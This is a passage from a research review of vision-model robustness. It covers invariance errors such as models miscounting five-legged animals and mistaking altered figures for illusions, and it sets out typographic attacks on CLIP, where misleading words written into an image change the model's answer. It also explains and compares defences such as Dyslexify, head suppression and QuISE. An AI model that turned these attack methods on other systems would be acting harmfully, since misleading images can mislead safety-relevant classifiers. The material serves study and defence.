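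### Why protection against one error can cause the other

A common defence against sensitivity errors trains a model to keep its answer for every change up to size ε. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no choice of ε prevents both errors. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes people give image x a different label. Pixel distance is a poor guide to what people see, so some harmless changes are larger than ε*(x). That leaves two cases:

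1. If ε is at most ε*(x), the defence doesn't cover those larger harmless changes, and one of them may still alter the model's answer. This is a sensitivity error.
2. If ε is greater than ε*(x), the defence covers a change that turns the image into something else, and the model keeps its old answer. This is an invariance error.

For example, the researchers replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple. They then added random noise to the original photograph, making a change of the same total size by a standard measure. People can see the pineapple but not the noise, so a rule that treats all changes of that size alike will be wrong about either the pineapple or the noise.

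A distance measure that matched human judgement would solve the problem. But anyone who had one could label a new image correctly by finding the nearest labelled example, so building the measure is as hard as the original task of labelling images. The tradeoff applies to defences that use a crude measure to decide which changes to ignore. It does not apply to all models, since a model that always agreed with people would make neither error.

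Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, because it was the only vision task on which anyone had trained strongly protected models. For each of 100 digits, a program searched for the most similar picture of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, then changed the original to look more like it, within a fixed limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and ordinary digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

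When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the program succeeded with 37% of the digits and the human editor with 88%. For the digits that people now read differently, the table shows how often, in percent, several models agreed with the new reading. All the models got 99% of the ordinary digits right.

| Model | A few pixels changed | Each pixel changed by up to 0.3 | Each pixel changed by up to 0.4 |
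|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 80 | 33 | 51 |
| ABS | 58 | 14 | 18 |
| Binary-ABS | 47 | 0 | 8 |
| Trained against changes of up to 0.3 | 56 | 0 | 16 |

The percentages come from small sets of images, but the unprotected network did best in every column. The researchers also trained a series of models against larger and larger changes, and those with more protection made more invariance errors.

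One model was mathematically guaranteed to give the original label for at least 87% of the test digits, even after any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the program's 100 altered digits, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's new labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The guarantee was mathematically sound, but the original label was no longer right for many of these pictures.

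Adding slightly rotated and shifted digits to the training data made the protected models agree with people more often. The models trained against large changes still did worse than the unprotected network, but the result suggests that describing more accurately what a model should ignore can weaken the tradeoff.

The argument doesn't apply directly to CLIP, because nobody trained CLIP to ignore all changes below a certain size. CLIP learned from captions, and from the renditions in its training data, to tolerate differences in style. But any training that makes a model ignore differences risks making it ignore some that matter.

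### Five-legged dogs

Large vision-language models make invariance errors when a familiar thing has an unfamiliar detail. For *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to draw well-known animals from the side and then add one leg to each. They checked the pictures by hand and kept 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. They then asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, to count the legs.

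On average, the models counted the altered animals' legs correctly 2.12% of the time. GPT-4.1 did best, at 9.52%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7 got none right. On a sample of unaltered pictures, all five models named the subjects and counted their parts perfectly. When they miscounted the altered animals' legs, 94% of their answers were the normal number for the animal. People could count the legs almost perfectly after looking for two seconds. GPT-5, which the researchers tested later, reached 4.76%.

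The models also missed a fourth stripe on an Adidas logo and extra rows on game boards. Accuracy averaged 17.05% across the benchmark's seven kinds of picture. It fell to 12.56% when the researchers wrote the subject's name, such as "Adidas", above the picture. These names were correct, unlike "iPod" on an apple, but they probably made the models more certain of what they were looking at, and so more likely to give the usual answer.

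More recent models still have the problem. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of pictures. One picture in each pair was normal, and the other showed an unusual number of some part, such as four ears on a rabbit. The models chose from four answers, with reasoning mostly switched off, and averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%.

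The two tests use different subjects and question formats, so the gap between 2% and 49.5% doesn't measure progress. The pattern of mistakes is similar, however. In *CounterCount*, the normal number accounted for 77% of errors on altered pictures. Models gave the normal number more often when a part was missing (64% to 67% of answers) than when there was an extra part (22% to 36%). Letting four of the models reason before answering raised their accuracy on altered pictures by only 3.8 points.

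### Illusions that aren't there

Familiar diagrams can cause the same error. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. *The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) includes a version in which one line is much longer. A model that recognised the figure and recalled the explanation would wrongly answer that the lines were equal.

Ullman made such a twin for each of ten illusions, along with a simpler control picture for all but one. The twin of the duck-rabbit drawing, for instance, was an ordinary duck. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini reported most of the twins and some of the control pictures as illusions. When the question began "In the following visual illusion", they reported all or nearly all of the twins as illusions. Ullman suggests that the models were matching the pictures to similar ones in their training data. With one twin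 per illusion, the test shows that the error exists but gives only a rough idea of how common it is.

Newer models have partly overcome it. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, drew 300 new pictures based on 25 illusions and tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. When a control picture contained a real difference of 10%, such as in line length, Sonnet picked the correct side at least 99% of the time. Haiku did so every time with reasoning and 77% of the time without it.

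Other control pictures still misled both models. In the Kanizsa triangle illusion, three discs with wedges cut out seem to form the corners of a white triangle. Watanabe turned the wedges outwards, which should remove the effect, but the models still reported a triangle in 90% to 100% of their answers. They also reported movement in altered versions of two patterns that normally seem to move. Watanabe didn't test people on the new drawings, but relied on earlier research to judge that the effect had gone.

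### Encoder or language model

A wrong leg count can arise outside the vision encoder. Vo and colleagues investigated this in a small LLaVA model that combines a SigLIP encoder with a half-billion-parameter language model. They averaged the encoder's patch embeddings for each picture and trained a simple classifier on these averages to distinguish four-legged mammals from five-legged ones.

| Where the answer came from | Accuracy (%) |
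|---|---|
| Classifier fitted to the encoder's output | 95.26 |
| Classifier fitted to the language model's last layer | 89.08 |
| The complete model's own answer | 49.71 |

The complete model did no better than guessing, because it answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals. Vo and colleagues conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg and the language model overrides this information with what it has memorised. The classifiers had an advantage, since they had trained on thousands of similar pictures. An image generator had added the fifth leg, so they may also have learned to detect traces of editing. But it seems the information was still present near the end of the model and didn't affect the answer.

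*Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) gives more evidence that the models can learn to use such information. Extra training on simple drawings of birds and four-legged animals raised two Qwen models' scores on the altered animals used by Vo and colleagues from 0% to between 22% and 35%. Both models could already count well when the pictures didn't conflict with prior knowledge. The training helped much less with other subjects, so it didn't teach the models to trust the picture in general.

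Alzahrani and colleagues' results make it harder to blame the language model alone. When they replaced the subject's name in the question with a general term, such as "animal" for "parrot", accuracy hardly changed. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised average accuracy on the altered pictures by 4.3 points. The sight of a familiar subject, rather than its name in the question, is therefore the main trigger for the usual number. Both sets of results fit an account in which the encoder identifies a dog and the language model adds that dogs have four legs.

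If so, the leg-counting errors aren't good evidence for OpenAI's claim about abstraction. A five-legged dog is still a dog, and an encoder that places it near other dogs has done what its training rewarded. The error arises when another part of the system uses the category to answer a question about a detail.

### When a picture counts as the thing itself

Mistaking a picture of something for the thing itself would be an invariance error that fits OpenAI's wording more closely. Suppose a life-size poster of a pedestrian replaces a real one. The right label stays the same if the model is used to search a photo collection for people, but changes if it is used to decide whether a car should brake. In the second use, a model that reports a pedestrian both times has made an invariance error.

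Models score higher on tests such as ImageNet-R if they ignore the difference between a real object and a rendition of it. A toy dog and a painted dog both count as dogs in these tests, but ignoring the difference could be a fault in a car's vision system. Recognising renditions may therefore have a drawback unrelated to writing in images.

The tradeoff isn't inevitable, because a model can represent both what a picture shows and how the subject is depicted. CLIP has units for style, and OpenAI also found one that responds to signs of digital alteration. A system could use such information to tell a poster from a person, but it would confuse the two if it used only the features they share.

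### A model with two kinds of evidence

A small calculation shows when protection against misleading labels would have a price. Suppose that a classifier gives each label a score that combines evidence from the picture and from any writing in it:

score = p + b · w

Here p is the pictorial evidence for the label, w is the written evidence, and b is the weight the classifier gives to writing. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For the apple with the "iPod" note, let the picture contribute 3 to "apple" and the note contribute 5 to "iPod", with no other evidence for either label.

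With b = 1, the scores are 3 for "apple" and 5 for "iPod", which gives "iPod" a probability of 88%. With b = 0.4, the score for "iPod" drops to 2, and "apple" has a probability of 73%. The two labels tie at b = 0.6.

The table also includes a card with only the word "iPod" on it, which has written evidence of 5 and no pictorial evidence. The other added picture is a sketch of an apple without writing, which has pictorial evidence of 2.

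| Picture | Right answer | Probability with b = 1 | Probability with b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple with an "iPod" note | apple | 12% | 73% |
| Card with the word "iPod" | iPod | 99% | 88% |
| Sketch of an apple | apple | 88% | 88% |

Lowering b corrects the answer for the apple and makes the model less certain about the card. The log-odds of the right answer are 3 − 5b for the apple and 5b for the card. They add up to 3, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount. This loss needn't change the model's answer, since any b between 0 and 0.6 gives the right label for both pictures. But real pictures vary, and a blurred apple with pictorial evidence of only 1 would need b below 0.2. At that weight, the model could miss faint or partly hidden writing in other pictures.

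The sketch contains no writing, so b has no effect on it. In this version of the model, an engineer could set b to zero without hurting performance on sketches.

That changes if the network merges the two kinds of evidence before the classifier calculates its scores, as a multimodal neuron might. Each label then has one feature, equal to p + w, and the classifier can only change the weight c of the whole feature:

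score = c · (p + w)

The apple with the note now scores 3c for "apple" and 5c for "iPod", so the classifier chooses "iPod" for every positive value of c. Lowering c from 1 to 0.4 reduces the probability of "iPod" from 88% to 69%, but it reduces the probability of "apple" for the sketch by the same amount. Lowering c therefore makes the classifier worse at recognising sketches without correcting its answer for the apple.

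A network could also partly merge the evidence. Suppose 40% of the written evidence passes through the shared feature and the rest takes a separate route. Switching off the separate route leaves "iPod" with a score of 2 against 3 for "apple", so "apple" wins with 73% probability and the sketch is unaffected. If 80% passes through the shared feature, "iPod" keeps a score of 4 and still wins. Finding some shared features in a network therefore doesn't establish a tradeoff, because the result depends on how much of the written evidence passes through them.

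Even if a single feature responds to both writing and drawings, an engineer might be able to reduce its response to writing alone. The feature receives input from earlier parts of the network, and if different parts detect letters and outlines, the engineer could weaken only the connections from the letter detectors. Giving less weight to writing does involve a tradeoff with reading, because the model becomes less responsive to useful writing as well as misleading writing. A tradeoff with recognising renditions requires the further assumption that the features for writing and drawings can't be separated anywhere in the network.

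## Separating reading from seeing

Since 2022, researchers have tried to stop misleading words in images from changing CLIP's answers without making it worse at other visual tasks. These attempts are the closest thing to a direct test of whether the features for writing and for pictures can be separated. They can only work on a mislabelled apple if the network still contains information about the apple after the word has changed its answer.

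### Two meanings in one embedding

One way to check what an embedding contains is to turn it back into a picture. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) describes DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator whose decoder draws pictures from CLIP image embeddings. The decoder starts from random noise, so a single embedding gives many variations that share whatever the embedding specifies. The researchers gave it the embedding of the apple with the "iPod" note. CLIP's probability for "Granny Smith" was close to zero, but the decoder still drew mostly apples and never drew an iPod.

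These two results are compatible because CLIP can assign a label almost no probability even when its cosine similarity is close to the top label's. The demonstration covers only a few pictures, but it shows that CLIP still represented the apple despite the word.

*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) tracked information about a pictured object and a word written on the picture through the network's layers. A vision transformer like CLIP's processes an extra embedding, called the class token, alongside those of the patches. At each layer, attention heads add information from the patches to the class token, and its final value becomes the embedding of the whole picture. The researchers wrote the name of a wrong category at a random place on each of a set of photographs from 100 ImageNet categories. After every layer, they fitted two simple classifiers to the class token, one to name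 the object and one to name the written word.

By the final layer, the second classifier identified the word more than 99% of the time in every model tested. It did badly in the early layers and then improved sharply in the second half of the network, while information about the object built up gradually. The 99% doesn't show that the model understood the words, because a classifier could distinguish 100 words in three standard fonts by their shapes. But the sudden rise suggested that a small number of components add information about the word to the class token. If so, an engineer could find those components and switch them off.

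### Earlier defences

The first defences didn't look for those components. Joanna Materzyńska, Antonio Torralba and David Bau (2022) learned a projection, a matrix that keeps some directions of the embedding and discards others, and used it to remove the directions that carry text. A method called PAINT, from the same year, trains a copy of the model further on the task that needs fixing. It then sets every weight to a value between the original and the retrained one:

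new weight = (1 − a) · original + a · retrained

A small a keeps the model close to its old behaviour, and a larger one gives more protection.

Defense-Prefix (2023) learns an artificial word and puts it in front of every category name, which changes the labels' embeddings but not the vision encoder. In tests on five encoders, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* found that this raised average accuracy from 45.6% to 67.8% on one set of photographs with misleading sticky notes, and lowered it by 0.1 points on ordinary photographs. Each picture's embedding stayed the same, so the embeddings must already have contained enough information to identify many of the objects once the labels' embeddings changed.

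Defense-Prefix therefore supports the evidence from DALL-E 2 and limits the fourth premise of OpenAI's argument. A classifier that uses CLIP's single embedding can often tell the object from the word if it is trained to.

### Switching off the heads that read

Dyslexify, the method that gives the paper by Hufe and colleagues its name, works inside the vision encoder and doesn't retrain anything. It has four steps:

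1. Add text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs that contain little writing of their own. For each attention head, measure how much of the attention that the class token pays to the patches goes to those with text.
2. Rank the heads by this score.
3. Starting from the top, set a head's contribution to the class token to zero. Keep it switched off if that improves accuracy on photographs with misleading words, and otherwise restore it.
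4. Stop when switching off the next head would put accuracy on ordinary photographs a full percentage point below the original model's, or when ten heads in a row have brought no improvement.

If A(t) is the attention that the class token pays to patch t, a head's score on one picture is

score = Σ A(t) over patches with text / Σ A(t) over all patches

and the method adds these scores up over the whole collection. High scores were rare, and the heads that stood out were all in the second half of the network. The rise in the word classifier's accuracy came only after the layers that contained them.

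The table gives percent accuracy before and after the procedure. The last column shows accuracy at matching a picture of a word to the right entry in a short list.

| Encoder | Heads switched off | Photographs with a misleading word | Ordinary photographs | Reading words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9 → 66.8 | 74.4 → 75.0 | 55.5 → 25.0 |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9 → 72.2 | 79.8 → 79.5 | 65.8 → 35.5 |
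| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1 → 75.3 | 83.7 → 83.4 | 63.5 → 51.3 |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7 → 68.8 | 83.2 → 82.6 | 65.1 → 51.4 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9 → 78.6 | 85.1 → 84.7 | 74.8 → 54.5 |

Switching off at most a tenth of the heads recovered 60% to 73% of the accuracy lost because of the words. On three sets of photographs with real misleading labels, accuracy rose by 9 to 31 points. On two further tests, of aircraft types and food types, every encoder lost about a point or less except ViT-L, which lost 1.7 points on aircraft and 1.2 on food.

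The same procedure helped a CLIP model built to detect melanoma, a skin cancer. On one set of images, misleading text cut the model's accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and Dyslexify raised it to 81.4%.

A head could attend to text without passing on what the text says, so Hufe and colleagues also tested cause and effect. The class token divides its attention between the patches and itself, and the shares add up to one. The researchers fixed the share that it pays to itself at a value α in the selected heads and shrank or stretched the rest to fit:

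attention to itself = α

attention to patch t = (1 − α) · A(t) / Σ A(t)

When α is 1, nothing from the patches reaches the class token through these heads. Raising α made misleading words less effective and lowering it made them more effective, as expected if these heads carry the word into the embedding.

The researchers also examined the ViT-B head with the highest score. On ordinary photographs, its attention to the patches fell into two groups. The photographs with the stronger response contained incidental text such as watermarks, so the head was responding to writing that nobody had added for the experiment.

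On the photographs with misleading words, a much simpler defence gave higher accuracy than Dyslexify for all five encoders. Hufe and colleagues ran a text detector on each picture and blurred whatever it found, which gave accuracies of 68.5% to 80.8%. Blurring has to run on every new picture, whereas Dyslexify changes the encoder once. Even with the words blurred, accuracy was about 4 to 6 points lower than on ordinary photographs, probably in part because the writing covered some of the object. Covered objects may also cause some of Dyslexify's remaining errors.

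Dyslexify is more informative than blurring about whether reading and seeing can be separated. Blurring removes the word before the image reaches the model, so it would work however the network was organised. Dyslexify works only if information about writing reaches the class token partly through attention heads that aren't needed to recognise photographs. A later unit may still respond to both a picture and a word, as Goh and colleagues found, but much of the information about the word seems to pass through separate heads, where it can be blocked.

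### Finding the heads without labels

Dyslexify needs labelled photographs because it checks accuracy after each head. Liu and colleagues avoided most of that work in July 2026 by probing each head with random directions and measuring which ones responded to added text. Their search used 1,280 images and took under a minute per encoder.

The same team's *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, from November 2026, fits a separate set of sparse features to each head in the last fifth of the network. For every feature it collects the N images that activate it most and calculates how alike they are:

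clarity = average cosine similarity over all pairs of the N images

A feature for mallards responds to pictures of mallards, whose CLIP embeddings are close together. A feature for lettering has lower clarity because it responds to product labels, watermarks and engraved plaques, which have little in common except the letters. Heads whose features have unusually low clarity for their layer are therefore likely to be the ones that respond to text in images.

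When the researchers wrote words from a list of five on all the images, the clarity ranking for one encoder no longer predicted which heads mattered. The score used CLIP to measure similarity, and CLIP placed images with the same word close together, so features for text looked as if they were about one kind of object. Measuring similarity with DINOv2, which was trained without captions, solved the problem.

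The researchers then suppressed the selected heads in two ways. The first applies to every picture, as in Dyslexify. The second first measures the size φ of each head's contribution to the class token on photographs without text, which gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. For a new picture it suppresses the head only if

(φ − μ) / σ > θ

where θ is a threshold chosen for each encoder. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five encoders. RTA-100, Disentangling and PAINT are the three sets of misleading labels that Hufe and colleagues had also used, and the last column covers ImageNet photographs to which an image-editing program had added text such as neon signs and billboards.

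| Method | Ordinary photographs | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Added signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| Low-clarity heads, always suppressed | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| Low-clarity heads, suppressed when unusually active | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 | 74.8 |

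The paper's headline figures are a gain of up to 46.9 points and a loss of up to 1%. The gain comes from one encoder, ViT-H/14, on the Disentangling set, which has fewer than 200 pictures. It falls to 38.1 points when the heads are suppressed only some of the time (conditional suppression). The 1% is an average, and the largest encoder lost about three points on ordinary photographs when suppression was always on. With conditional suppression, no encoder lost more than half a point.

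To check that the choice of heads mattered, the researchers switched off random sets of the same number of heads from the same layers, twenty times for each encoder. On average, this lowered accuracy on mislabelled photographs for three of the five encoders, and accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 3.9 to 11.6 points. CLIP evidently needs many of the heads in its late layers to recognise objects, but not most of the reading heads.

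### What the model can no longer read

Removing a model's ability to read protects it from misleading words but also prevents it from using helpful ones. In the word-matching test, Dyslexify lowered the accuracy of ViT-B and ViT-L by about 30 points each, roughly half of their original accuracy. Hufe and colleagues recommend their modified encoders only where the danger from misleading text outweighs the value of reading. *Label-Free Localization* leaves the study of lost reading ability to future work.

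Conditional suppression probably has the same drawback. It takes effect when a head is unusually active, which happens when the picture contains writing, useful or not. A shop sign would trigger it as easily as a misleading note.

*Read or Ignore?* measures reading and seeing on the same scenes. Its benchmark, RIO-Bench, starts from photographs that already come with questions about their text, and adds questions about the objects in them. Each kind of question has a version of the photograph with misleading text added. For an object question, the added word names something that isn't in the photograph. For a text question, a language model writes a plausible wrong answer, such as "Go" when the word on the sign is "Stop", and a program places it away from the text needed to answer the question.

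The paper compares three ways of protecting LLaVA-1.5-7B. The first is a prompt that makes the model reason step by step about the object. The second is extra training on object questions with misleading words, where the model should always ignore the added text. The third is extra training on both kinds of question. The table gives the scores out of 100, with multiple-choice answers for the object questions.

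| Version | Object question | Object question, misleading text | Text question | Text question, misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.5 | 73.7 | 49.5 | 45.1 |
| Reasoning prompt | 86.1 | 71.4 | 46.1 | 42.1 |
| Trained to ignore text | 97.6 | 98.1 | 30.3 | 22.6 |
| Trained on both | 97.4 | 97.9 | 53.3 | 53.3 |

Training the model only to ignore text cut its reading score by 39%. In the 13B version, the score fell from 54.5 to 15.3. Training on questions that require reading text as well as questions that require ignoring it gave almost the same protection against misleading text and slightly improved reading. The loss of reading therefore came from rewarding the model only for ignoring text, and a model that receives the question along with the picture can learn both skills.

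The near-perfect scores on object questions call for some caution because the misleading word was always one of the wrong options, so a model could learn to rule out whichever option appeared in the picture. That would explain why both trained versions did slightly better with the misleading word than without it. But it can't fully explain the improvement, because scores also rose on open-ended questions, which offer no options to rule out.

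Suppressing heads has helped large models much less than it has helped CLIP. Dyslexify protects only the class token, so the text remains in the patch embeddings that large models use. Liu and colleagues disabled heads for all the patches, but this helped only a little. In their later paper, disabling randomly chosen heads worked about as well as disabling the selected ones on the two easier levels of misleading text in RIO-Bench, which has three. The clear separation found in CLIP's class token may not exist in the patch embeddings, or the language model may get the word in some other way.

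### Editing the picture instead

Lu and colleagues' method, QuISE (August 2026), changes the text in the picture and leaves the model as it is. It prompts the model to identify which pieces of text could affect its answer to the current question. It then makes two edited pictures, replacing each of those pieces with a word unrelated to the question or the picture, and using a different word in each version. If the model gives the same valid answer for both edited pictures, QuISE uses that answer. Otherwise it keeps the answer to the original picture.

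QuISE in effect tests whether an answer depends on the text in a picture, by comparing the model's answers on two copies with different text. Suppose a mug has a note on it that reads "bowl". In one copy the note reads "theory" instead, and in the other it reads "rhythm". If someone asks what the object is, the model should say "mug" both times, and QuISE accepts that as the corrected answer. If someone asks what the note says, the two answers differ, so QuISE goes back to the original picture and answers "bowl".

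Lu and colleagues tested QuISE on 8,558 pictures with misleading text, including those from SCAM. It corrected 68% to 75% of the errors the text caused in four models, and made 0.5% to 1.1% of the right answers wrong. Accuracy rose from 46.8% to 78.0% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 72.7% to 85.8% for GPT-4.1 mini. On 9,006 predictions for ordinary pictures that required no reading, QuISE never turned a right answer into a wrong one.

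Qwen2.5-VL also kept about 80% of its original performance on questions about useful text, compared with 40% when the method made only one edited copy and always relied on it. Deleting the selected text instead gave 0.9 to 2.5 points higher accuracy on the misleading pictures, but kept far less of the reading performance.

QuISE requires extra computation, since each question can take several more passes through the model as well as programs to find, erase and redraw text. It also needs a question, so it can't protect an image search engine that computes its embeddings in advance.

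### Giving the encoder an instruction

A vision encoder could also take the question into account. In *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception*, Mao, Lin and Chu (2026) describe an encoder, trained at Google, that receives a written instruction together with the picture. They used about 16 million questions and answers that a language model had written about ImageNet photographs, and trained the encoder to place each picture near the right answer to the question. The same picture can then have one embedding for its object and another for its text.

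The researchers tested it on ImageNet photographs with the name of a wrong category written on them. When the task was to report the word, accuracy rose from 10.5% for the ordinary SigLIP 2 encoder to 39.0%. When the instruction was "Ignoring text, what is the object?", accuracy rose only from 48.3% to 51.5%.

So far, the instruction is much better at making the encoder read text than at making it ignore text. The small gain in ignoring text may understate the protection, because the extra training seems to have made the encoder worse at naming objects in general. In a related test on ImageNet photographs, a version of the model reached only 68.2% with the best instruction the researchers found, well below the strongest SigLIP 2 models. Mao and colleagues also note that text encoders often handle negation badly, which could make an instruction to ignore text hard to follow.

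### The missing test on drawings

All these results concern photographs. To find out whether CLIP must be weak to words in order to recognise renditions, someone would have to remove the weakness and then test the model on renditions. The published results for Dyslexify, the label-free method and QuISE include no scores on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch. Dyslexify and QuISE were checked for side effects on photographs of aircraft, food and 100 ImageNet categories, and the label-free method was checked only on the ImageNet categories.

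The comparison would take little work because Hufe and colleagues have released their modified encoders. A researcher could run both test sets through each encoder before and after the change, but would have to score separately any renditions that contain helpful writing, such as the title on a poster. If drawings without text lost no more accuracy than photographs, reading text and recognising drawings would be separable in practice. If drawings lost much more, the heads that process text would also be helping to recognise drawings, which would be the best support yet for OpenAI's suggestion of a shared cause.

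Two studies suggest that the damage would be small. Dyslexify switches off only a few attention heads, and accuracy on most kinds of photographs barely falls. The model that Lin and colleagues trained without text kept its relative accuracy on unusual images, although they averaged the results for drawings and photographs together.

But Dyslexify's stopping rule uses only photographs, so the procedure could switch off a head that matters for drawings but hardly at all for photographs without registering any loss. The heads also respond more to the shapes of letters than to their meaning. When *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* replaced words with scrambled letter shapes, the ranking of heads hardly changed in ViT-B/16 and stayed similar in the larger ViT-H/14. A pencil sketch also consists of thin dark strokes on a light background, so these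 heads may respond to sketches too.

Sketches may activate those heads in some encoders but not others. In ViT-H/14, the signal mostly disappeared when the researchers replaced letters with textures or plain borders, so its reading heads seem fairly specific to writing. In ViT-B/16, ranking the heads by their response to a plain border worked almost as well as ranking them by their response to text, so a loss on drawings would be less surprising there.

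### Cues that contain no letters

Even a perfect defence against writing in images would leave CLIP's other associations in place. The attack by Gandelsman and colleagues adds objects that share units with a wrong category, and it uses no text for the reading heads to pass on. Switching those heads off doesn't change the later units. A unit like the Spider-Man one would lose much of its input from the written word but keep its input from the costume. The prejudiced associations that OpenAI reported would also remain, to the extent that pictures trigger them.

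Logos and symbols fall between text and pictures. Suppressing the reading heads might weaken the effect of the golden arches and the dollar signs, since both are also characters. An emblem with no lettering, like the Qantas kangaroo, would probably still affect the model, and so would a picture of coins. No one has tested any of the defences on such pictures.
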